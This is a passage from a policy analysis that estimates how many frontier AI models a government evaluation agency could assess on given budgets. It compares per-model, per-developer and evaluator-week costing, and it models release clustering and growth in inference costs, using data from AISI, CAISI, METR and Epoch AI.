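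That comparison is fair only if both agencies tested the same version to the same depth. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors design their tests differently and have no technical standards to follow, which makes results hard to compare. Repeating someone else's test may also require a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, which assessors often can't get.

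### Differences in risk and work other than testing

Models don't all need the same amount of testing. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a check of the developer's own work may be enough for models far from dangerous levels of ability, while models near or above those levels might also need independent tests. The Forum's members are developers, who would benefit from lighter checks, but the IAEA also concentrates its effort where the risk is greatest.

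A per-model budget can allow for this by setting a separate price for each depth of testing. The IAEA found that varying the effort did not need to cost more overall. When it applied a more consistent method to 45 countries, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. An AI agency would find it harder to sort models by risk, because it has no measure equivalent to the time needed to process enough nuclear material for a bomb. When AISI described its early work, it had only begun to define the levels of ability that should trigger action.

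Much oversight, such as expert review of a developer's evidence and test designs, also involves no testing. The Frontier Model Forum says reviews of test designs are most valuable early, while the developer can still improve the designs. At that point there may be no finished model to count.

An agency can include this work in its fixed cost and count only the marginal cost in its price per model. The budget formula N = (B − F) / m already separates the two. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do something similar when they raise most of their fee revenue from yearly charges. But the fixed cost would then depend partly on how many developers the agency oversees, so the agency should not assume F stays the same as the industry grows.

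### Paying per assessment

A fixed fee per model rewards shallow testing. Under Curl's $200,000 fee, an evaluator that runs the illustrative cyber test keeps $124,000 after costs in the middle staffing case, which takes ten person-weeks, and $181,500, or 46% more, in the low case, which takes three.

Ministers may judge a public agency by the number of models it tests. With $6 million, the hypothetical agency could test 20 models at $300,000 each or screen 120 at $50,000. If it reported only the number of models, screening would make it look six times as productive.

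If developers pay per model, they may also try to lower the count by calling a new model an update. The FDA limits disputes over what counts as an application or a product by defining both in writing. It also collects the application fee at submission, so approving the drug does not increase that fee. An AI agency could copy both rules, although a new model would be harder to define than a new strength of a drug.

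Paying evaluators by the hour removes their reason to stop early but rewards slow work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects its new caps to make its work more efficient. But a cap would give an outside evaluator a reason to stop early again, because hours beyond it would be unpaid.

Under either arrangement, the buyer has to check the work. It can require a minimum number of runs, a minimum token budget and a set amount of elicitation, and pay someone else to repeat part of the test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who repeat tests usually choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A buyer worried about shallow testing should also have some unremarkable results repeated, because an evaluator who doesn't look hard enough will get unremarkable results. The buyer could also give the evaluator a model with known dangerous abilities,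 to see whether the evaluator finds them.

### Other units for an AI agency

An agency could instead budget by developer, risk area or week of evaluator time, though the public record only partly supports each of these.

| Unit | Best suited to | Main weakness | Public data | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Release decisions | Updates and new scaffolds | METR's dated results; AISI's and CAISI's totals | Depth of each test |
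| Developer per year | Internal models and company practices | Developers differ greatly | METR's study of four companies; Curl's estimate of 45 companies to audit | Staff time per company |
| Risk area | Task suites and human studies | Does not show how many models the money covers | Prices of cyber runs; size of the biology trial | Institutes' spending by area |
| Evaluator week | Staff work of any kind | Excludes computing | Pay scales and access periods | Number of people on each assessment |

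A yearly budget per developer would cover updates and internal models without a dispute over each version. The FDA already charges makers of generic drugs partly by size, with yearly fees of $1,927,291 for a large firm and $192,729 for a small one, according to RAPS. But size is a poor guide to the danger of an AI system, because a small company can release a very capable model. METR's three-month study of four companies gives a rough idea of the staff cost. METR did not report how many people took part, but five people working full time would have cost about $437,500 at IFP's rate, or $109,000 per company.

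Budgeting by risk area suits work that covers many models at once, such as the biology trial. Separate budgets would also make it obvious if a government was spending money on cyber tests and almost none on biology. But the teams would share access to each model and much of the same software, so the agency could easily count those costs twice.

The evaluator week is the easiest unit to price, but the price depends on which overheads it includes. A 40-hour week costs $6,160 at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reduced rate, close to the $6,700 that IFP's assumption implies, and $13,480 at the full rate. At the full rate, the ten person-weeks in the middle staffing case would cost $134,800 instead of $67,300, if staff spent all of that time directly on the assessment. An agency that had to recover all its costs from developers might therefore need to charge about twice what its staff cost.

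For many smaller licenses, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges a flat fee based on staff hours. It averages the hours its staff spent on each type of application over five years and multiplies the result by its hourly rate. An AI agency could set its price for each depth of assessment in the same way. If its staff also recorded which developer and risk area their hours went to, it could calculate the cost by any of the four units. The agency would need to average over a much shorter period, because the tasks that models can complete are getting longer quickly.

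## How many models a year a given budget covers

Whether a budget is large enough depends on how many models developers release and when. A budget that looks large enough for the year can still leave an agency short of testers in a month with many releases.

### Frontier releases in one year

Epoch AI publishes a dated list of models scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model needs results from at least four benchmarks to get a score, and Epoch AI concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier. The last twelve months of the list, from August 14, 2025 to August 13, 2026, contain 75 models from 13 developers, compared with 67 models in the twelve months before.

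Only seven of the 75 models set a record on the index. An agency that tested only those would miss models that were almost as strong. Claude Opus 5 fell 0.9 points short of the record in July 2026, and the 90% confidence interval for the record holder, Claude Fable 5, is more than 6 points wide.

The table therefore adds a middle group of models that scored within 5 points of the record on the day they came out. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

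| Developer | All listed models | Within 5 points of the record | Record-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Google | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Five others | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 24 | 7 |

The middle count of 24 models depends on the 5-point limit. A 3-point limit gives 15 models and a 6-point limit gives 29. The 5-point limit narrowly excludes Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI thought worth testing within a week of its release. The 24 include three OpenAI models twice, in an ordinary and a stronger Pro version, so an agency that tested each pair together would do 21 assessments. Claude Mythos Preview, which both METR and AISI tested, is not on the list.

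The broad count of 75 is probably too low for late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, the number of models Epoch AI tracks has grown from 151 to 242 since GPT-5.2's release on December 11, 2025. That is 91 more in less than a year, although some may be older models that Epoch AI scored late. DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), which records additions to the company's model tracker, lists 26 models released between August 12 and October 7, 2026, a rate of 166 a year. But DemandSphere counts generously. For example, it lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 separately, although they are the same model with two levels of safeguards.

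In its larger database, Epoch AI instead defines frontier models as those that were among the top ten by training compute when they were released. A regulator would find that definition hard to apply without data from developers, because Epoch AI's least certain estimates of training compute could be wrong by a factor of 30.

### How long governments have to test

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 working days, close to the European code's 20 and to the four weeks in the high staffing case. But 30 days is a maximum, and most access periods that developers have disclosed are much shorter.

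The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. That power includes no set period for testing before release, so an agency that relied on it might do much of its work on models already in use.

Some developers create a testing period by releasing a model in stages. According to DemandSphere, OpenAI gave about 20 organizations approved by the US government a preview of GPT-5.6 roughly two weeks before its public release on July 9. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders.

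Open-weight models often have a similar gap between launch and the release of their weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights 11 days later. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch, once it had finished a safety review. An agency's findings are most useful before the weights come out, because a developer can restrict a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

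### What one more assessment would cost

The next table gives the estimated marginal cost of each depth of assessment, based on the prices in earlier sections. The estimates use IFP's assumed staff cost of $350,000 per person per year.

| Item | Screening | Standard | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: 3, 10 or 40 person-weeks | $20,200 | $67,300 | $269,200 |
| One pass through the tests | $18,600 | $18,600 | $18,600 |
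| Elicitation trials | – | $37,200 | $37,200 |
| Extra runs to find rare successes | – | – | $108,400 |
| Attacks on safeguards | – | – | $60,600 |
| Human study | – | – | $24,000 |
| Total | $38,800 | $123,100 | $518,000 |

The inputs come from these figures and assumptions:

- The person-weeks are those of the low, middle and high staffing cases. Matching each case to a depth of assessment is an assumption.
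- One pass combines the illustrative cyber bill of $8,650 with the $9,940 that Artificial Analysis spent on Claude Fable 5. The second sum stands in for tests of biology, sabotage and other risks, whose real prices could be quite different.
- Elicitation costs as much as two further passes, as in the earlier example of trials on a practice set.
- The extra runs raise the number of attempts at each of AISI's 78 cyber tasks from 10 to 149, enough to rule out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence.
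- Three specialists attack the safeguards for three weeks. One METR employee spent three weeks on similar work, and the number of specialists is an assumption.
- The human study uses METR's design with ten people for each of two models. The laboratory biology trial is part of the fixed cost.

The low case halves every item, and the high case doubles it. For computing, experiments on shortening agent tests support a saving of about half, and GPT-6 Astra's token prices are twice those on which the cyber testing cost is based. The factor of two for staff is a guess.

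| Depth | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | $19,500 | $39,000 | $78,000 |
| Standard | $61,500 | $123,000 | $246,000 |
| Deep | $259,000 | $518,000 | $1,036,000 |

### Coverage at three budgets

An agency that has $50 million a year and spends 60% of it on fixed costs has $20 million left for assessments. Dividing that by the middle price of a standard assessment gives the number it could afford each year.

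1. Yearly budget, B: $50 million
2. Fixed cost, F: 60% of $50 million = $30 million
3. Money left for assessments, B − F: $20 million
4. Marginal cost, m: $123,000
5. Number of models, N: $20 million / $123,000 = 162
6. Average cost: $50 million / 162 = $309,000 per model

The next table repeats the calculation for other cases. Each cell gives the number of models at the middle price, followed by the range from the high price to the low price. Every figure assumes the agency does only one kind of assessment.

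| Budget | Fixed share | Left for assessments | Screening | Standard | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40% | $6 million | 153 (76–307) | 48 (24–97) | 11 (5–23) |
| $10 million | 60% | $4 million | 102 (51–205) | 32 (16–65) | 7 (3–15) |
| $10 million | 80% | $2 million | 51 (25–102) | 16 (8–32) | 3 (1–7) |
| $50 million | 40% | $30 million | 769 (384–1,538) | 243 (121–487) | 57 (28–115) |
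| $50 million | 60% | $20 million | 512 (256–1,025) | 162 (81–325) | 38 (19–77) |
| $50 million | 80% | $10 million | 256 (128–512) | 81 (40–162) | 19 (9–38) |
| $150 million | 40% | $90 million | 2,307 (1,153–4,615) | 731 (365–1,463) | 173 (86–347) |
| $150 million | 60% | $60 million | 1,538 (769–3,076) | 487 (243–975) | 115 (57–231) |
| $150 million | 80% | $30 million | 769 (384–1,538) | 243 (121–487) | 57 (28–115) |

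Many of these numbers are far larger than the supply of models. An agency with $50 million or more could afford to screen every model on Epoch AI's list.

The smallest budget is the amount Congress allowed CAISI for 2026, and $50 million is the bottom of Curl's range for an international body. IFP's plan for CAISI gives some support for the middle fixed share, because it allocates 64% of the money for its two main testing programs to developing tests and standards, which is mostly a fixed cost. The 80% share is less plausible for the largest budget, where it would mean spending $120 million a year before testing any models.

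In practice an agency would mix depths. It could give the seven record-setting models a deep assessment, the other 17 near the record a standard one, and the remaining 51 a screening:

7 × $518,000 + 17 × $123,000 + 51 × $39,000 = $7.7 million

This program needs a budget of about $19 million if the fixed share is 60%, $13 million if it is 40%, and $39 million if it is 80%. Testers would spend 666 person-weeks on it, the work of about 15 people for a year of 46 working weeks.

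With $10 million and a fixed share of 60%, the agency could either assess the seven record-setting models deeply and screen nine others, or give all 24 near-record models a standard assessment and screen 26 others. The second plan would cover most of the models that might be dangerous, but it would include no human studies, no attacks on safeguards and too few runs to find rare successes.

With $50 million and the same fixed share, the agency could assess all 24 near-record models deeply and give every other model on the list a standard assessment. Assessing all 75 deeply would take about $97 million at the middle prices. A larger budget would pay for more thorough tests or for research, because the list contains no more models.

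### Comparison with what evaluators have done

AISI tests about 14 models a year on a planned budget of about $88 million. With a fixed share of 80%, the formula predicts 142 standard assessments or 33 deep ones. At the high price for a deep assessment it predicts 16, the only result close to AISI's actual output.

AISI probably spends less than that on each model and more than 80% of its budget on other work. Fourteen deep assessments at the middle price would cost $7.3 million, about 8% of its budget, and the other 92% would count as fixed cost in the formula. The coverage table therefore describes an agency whose main job is testing. An institute with AISI's mandate would assess fewer models than the table shows for the same budget.

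The formula fits the two smaller evaluators better. With a fixed share of 80% and the middle price for a standard assessment, it gives 17 models a year for METR's estimated payroll and 24 for CAISI's $15 million. The actual figures are about 17 for METR and about 27 evaluations for CAISI. The match is weak evidence because neither organization publishes its fixed cost, and a fixed share of 60% would give METR 34 models.

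Of the 24 near-record models, 19 came out between August 14, 2025 and May 8, 2026, when METR, a small evaluator, last updated its results page. METR had published time horizons for nine of those 19. Three of the ten it had not covered were Pro versions of OpenAI models released the same day, but the other seven included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI's full list for those months has 48 models, and METR had covered only the same nine, or 19%.

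### Testing Curl's proposal

Curl's fee system for an international AI organization sets a fee of $200,000 for each of 45 audits a year, or $9 million in total.

At the middle price, 45 standard assessments cost $5.5 million. The remaining $3.5 million would have to cover the fixed cost, so the plan works only if the fixed cost stays below about 38% of income. Forty-five deep assessments would cost $23.3 million, more than twice what the fees would raise.

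The number of companies is a larger problem. Curl assumes 45 paying companies, but only 13 developers have models on Epoch AI's list for the year. If only those 13 paid, the income would fall to $2.6 million, which would not cover screening all 75 models even if there were no fixed cost.

A fee per company would also depend little on how much work each company's models require. OpenAI would pay $200,000 for 15 models, or about $13,300 each, which is roughly a third of the middle price of a screening. Mistral would pay the same $200,000 for its one model on the list. Charging $200,000 per model would raise $15 million from the 75 releases. Standard assessments of all 75 would cost $9.2 million, leaving $5.8 million for the fixed cost.

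At a fixed share of 60%, Curl's separate range of $50 million to $500 million a year would pay for 38 to 386 deep assessments. Deep assessments of all 75 listed models at today's middle prices would need about $97 million, so only enforcement, research or much more expensive tests could justify the upper part of the range.

### Which assumption matters most

In the case worked out line by line, $50 million covers 162 standard assessments. The next table changes one input to that case at a time.

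| Input | Change that allows more models | Change that allows fewer models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of assessment | Screening: 512 | Deep: 38 | 13 |
| Fixed share of the budget | 40%: 243 | 80%: 81 | 3 |
| Staff time | 5 person-weeks: 223 | 20 person-weeks: 105 | 2.1 |
| Computing per model | Half: 210 | Double: 111 | 1.9 |
| Yearly cost of an employee | $170,000: 226 | $543,000: 124 | 1.8 |

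Depth matters most, and the agency can choose it.

The fixed share comes second, and its effect grows as it rises. A small increase in the fixed cost, ΔF, reduces the number of models by the fraction

ΔF / (B − F)

When fixed costs take 60% of the budget, moving another 1% of the budget into them reduces the number of assessments by 2.5%, and when they take 90%, the same shift reduces it by 10%. An institute with large research programs could therefore lose much of its testing capacity to a modest overrun elsewhere, unless it protected the testing money in a separate budget.

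Staff time and computing have similar effects here, whereas inference was only a sixth of the marginal cost for the hypothetical agency described at the start. The difference comes from elicitation, which triples the number of passes through the tests and raises inference to 45% of the cost of a standard assessment.

### If inference costs triple every year

Even a small inference bill can grow to make up most of the marginal cost. Suppose inference is 5% of that cost today and triples every year while everything else stays level. The table shows the marginal cost, with today's set at 100, and how many models the agency could test on a budget that now covers 100.

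| | Inference | Everything else | Marginal cost | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 15 | 95 | 110 | 90 |
| After 2 years | 45 | 95 | 140 | 71 |
| After 3 years | 135 | 95 | 230 | 43 |

Inference passes everything else during the third year. In general, if inference starts as a share s of the cost and grows by a factor g each year, it overtakes the rest after

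t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln g

years. With s = 0.05 and g = 3, t is 2.7. For the first two years, the agency would lose less than a third of its coverage and might put off asking for more money. In the third year alone it would lose another 28 models.

The standard assessment priced above would reach that point much sooner, because inference is already 45% of its cost. With the same tripling, the $20 million that covers 162 models would cover 85 after one year, 35 after two years and 12 after three.

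Whether inference costs will triple depends mainly on the tests. They may hardly grow if the benchmark stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that inference costs for SWE-bench Verified grew by a factor of 1.1 a year. At that rate, the agency could still test 141 models after three years.

But an agency has to keep making its tasks harder. Epoch AI found that the record on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the horizon is doubling about 2.8 times a year, a sevenfold increase. Tasks that kept pace would need about 4 to 7 times as many tokens each year, based on the relationship AISI found between task length and tokens. Holding the rise in the bill to threefold would then require lower token prices or more efficient models. However, the 5-point estimate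 dates from the launch of the index and may no longer hold.

Models behind the frontier should get cheaper to test. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on graduate-level science questions and tracked the lowest price in each group. That price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest-scoring group. An agency could therefore keep screening models in the lower part of the list while spending more on each model at the top.

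### Models that arrive together

Yearly totals hide the problem of timing. Suppose an agency has six teams, each of which takes four weeks to assess a model, and each team works 46 weeks a year after leave and public holidays. Its yearly capacity is

6 teams × 46 weeks / 4 weeks per model = 69 models

That is nearly enough for every model on Epoch AI's list. But if seven models arrive on the same day, one has to wait four weeks.

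Developers release models in clusters. Eleven of the 75 came out in the 17 days from July 8 to July 24, 2026. The table shows what would have happened if the six teams had been idle on July 8, received each model on its release date and evaluated the models in that order.

| Model | Release | Start of test | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | July 8 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | July 9 | None |
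| Inkling-Small | July 15 | July 15 | None |
| Inkling | July 15 | August 5 | 21 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | August 6 | 21 days |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 21 | August 6 | 16 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | August 6 | 13 days |

The agency would have finished evaluating Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the eleven, on September 3, almost six weeks after its release. It would have started on Kimi K3 ten days after Moonshot had planned to publish the weights. These dates are optimistic, because three of the teams would still have been busy with models released in June.

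The six teams would also have fallen behind in September. DemandSphere recorded six releases on September 21 and 22, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which would have occupied every team until October 19 or 20. Three more models followed from September 28 to 30. The last, Gemini 4 Argon, which Artificial Analysis scored level with GPT-6 Astra, would have waited 20 days for a team.

Access before release would let the agency start earlier but would not shorten the queue. If every developer gave 30 days' notice, the July models would have arrived in June, still close together.

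### Spare staff, priorities and lighter tests

An agency could hire for the busiest month, July, when it would need 11 teams to start assessing every model on the day it came out. Those teams could assess 126 models a year. If each team has ten people at IFP's rate, six teams cost $21 million a year and 11 cost $38.5 million. The agency would pay the extra $17.5 million every year, however busy the teams were.

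Permanent teams also change the cost per model. The deep assessment above includes $269,200 for 40 person-weeks, which is right only if the agency can stop paying people when they finish. If six permanent teams assessed only the 24 near-record models, their pay would come to $875,000 per model. Most of that pay would belong in the fixed cost, and the number of models in the coverage table would then depend on the number of teams as well as the budget.

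An agency would save the most by assessing the strongest models first. Only three of the eleven July models were within 5 points of the record. If each of the year's 24 near-record models had been assessed for four weeks from its release date, at most five assessments would have been under way at once, in February and March 2026. Five teams could therefore have covered them all, provided no one took leave during busy periods. Five teams cost $17.5 million a year, less than half the cost of 11 teams.

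A general index is an imperfect guide to danger, though. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its field. A strong biology model could therefore be at the back of the queue. Epoch AI also publishes a separate index for cyber abilities, which an agency could use alongside the general one.

An agency also can't set priorities by whether a release looks minor. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the model behind GLM-5.2, and the reported score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to DemandSphere. An agency that classed GLM-5.3 as a small update would have missed this gain in the kind of ability it was looking for.

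Lighter tests reduce that risk because every model gets at least some attention quickly. At three person-weeks each, 33 people could screen all eleven July models in one week and then decide which needed more work. Cutting the four-week assessments to two weeks would also help by reducing the longest wait in the July example from 21 days to seven, and the agency would finish with Claude Opus 5 on August 7 instead of September 3. But the shorter assessments would include less elicitation and fewer checks on the models that most needed them.

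More staff or shorter tests will not help if a shared usage cap keeps the teams waiting in the busiest weeks. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that short testing periods and limited access both result from a voluntary system in which evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. An agency planning for busy months might therefore gain more from guaranteed access and a higher usage cap than from a seventh team.
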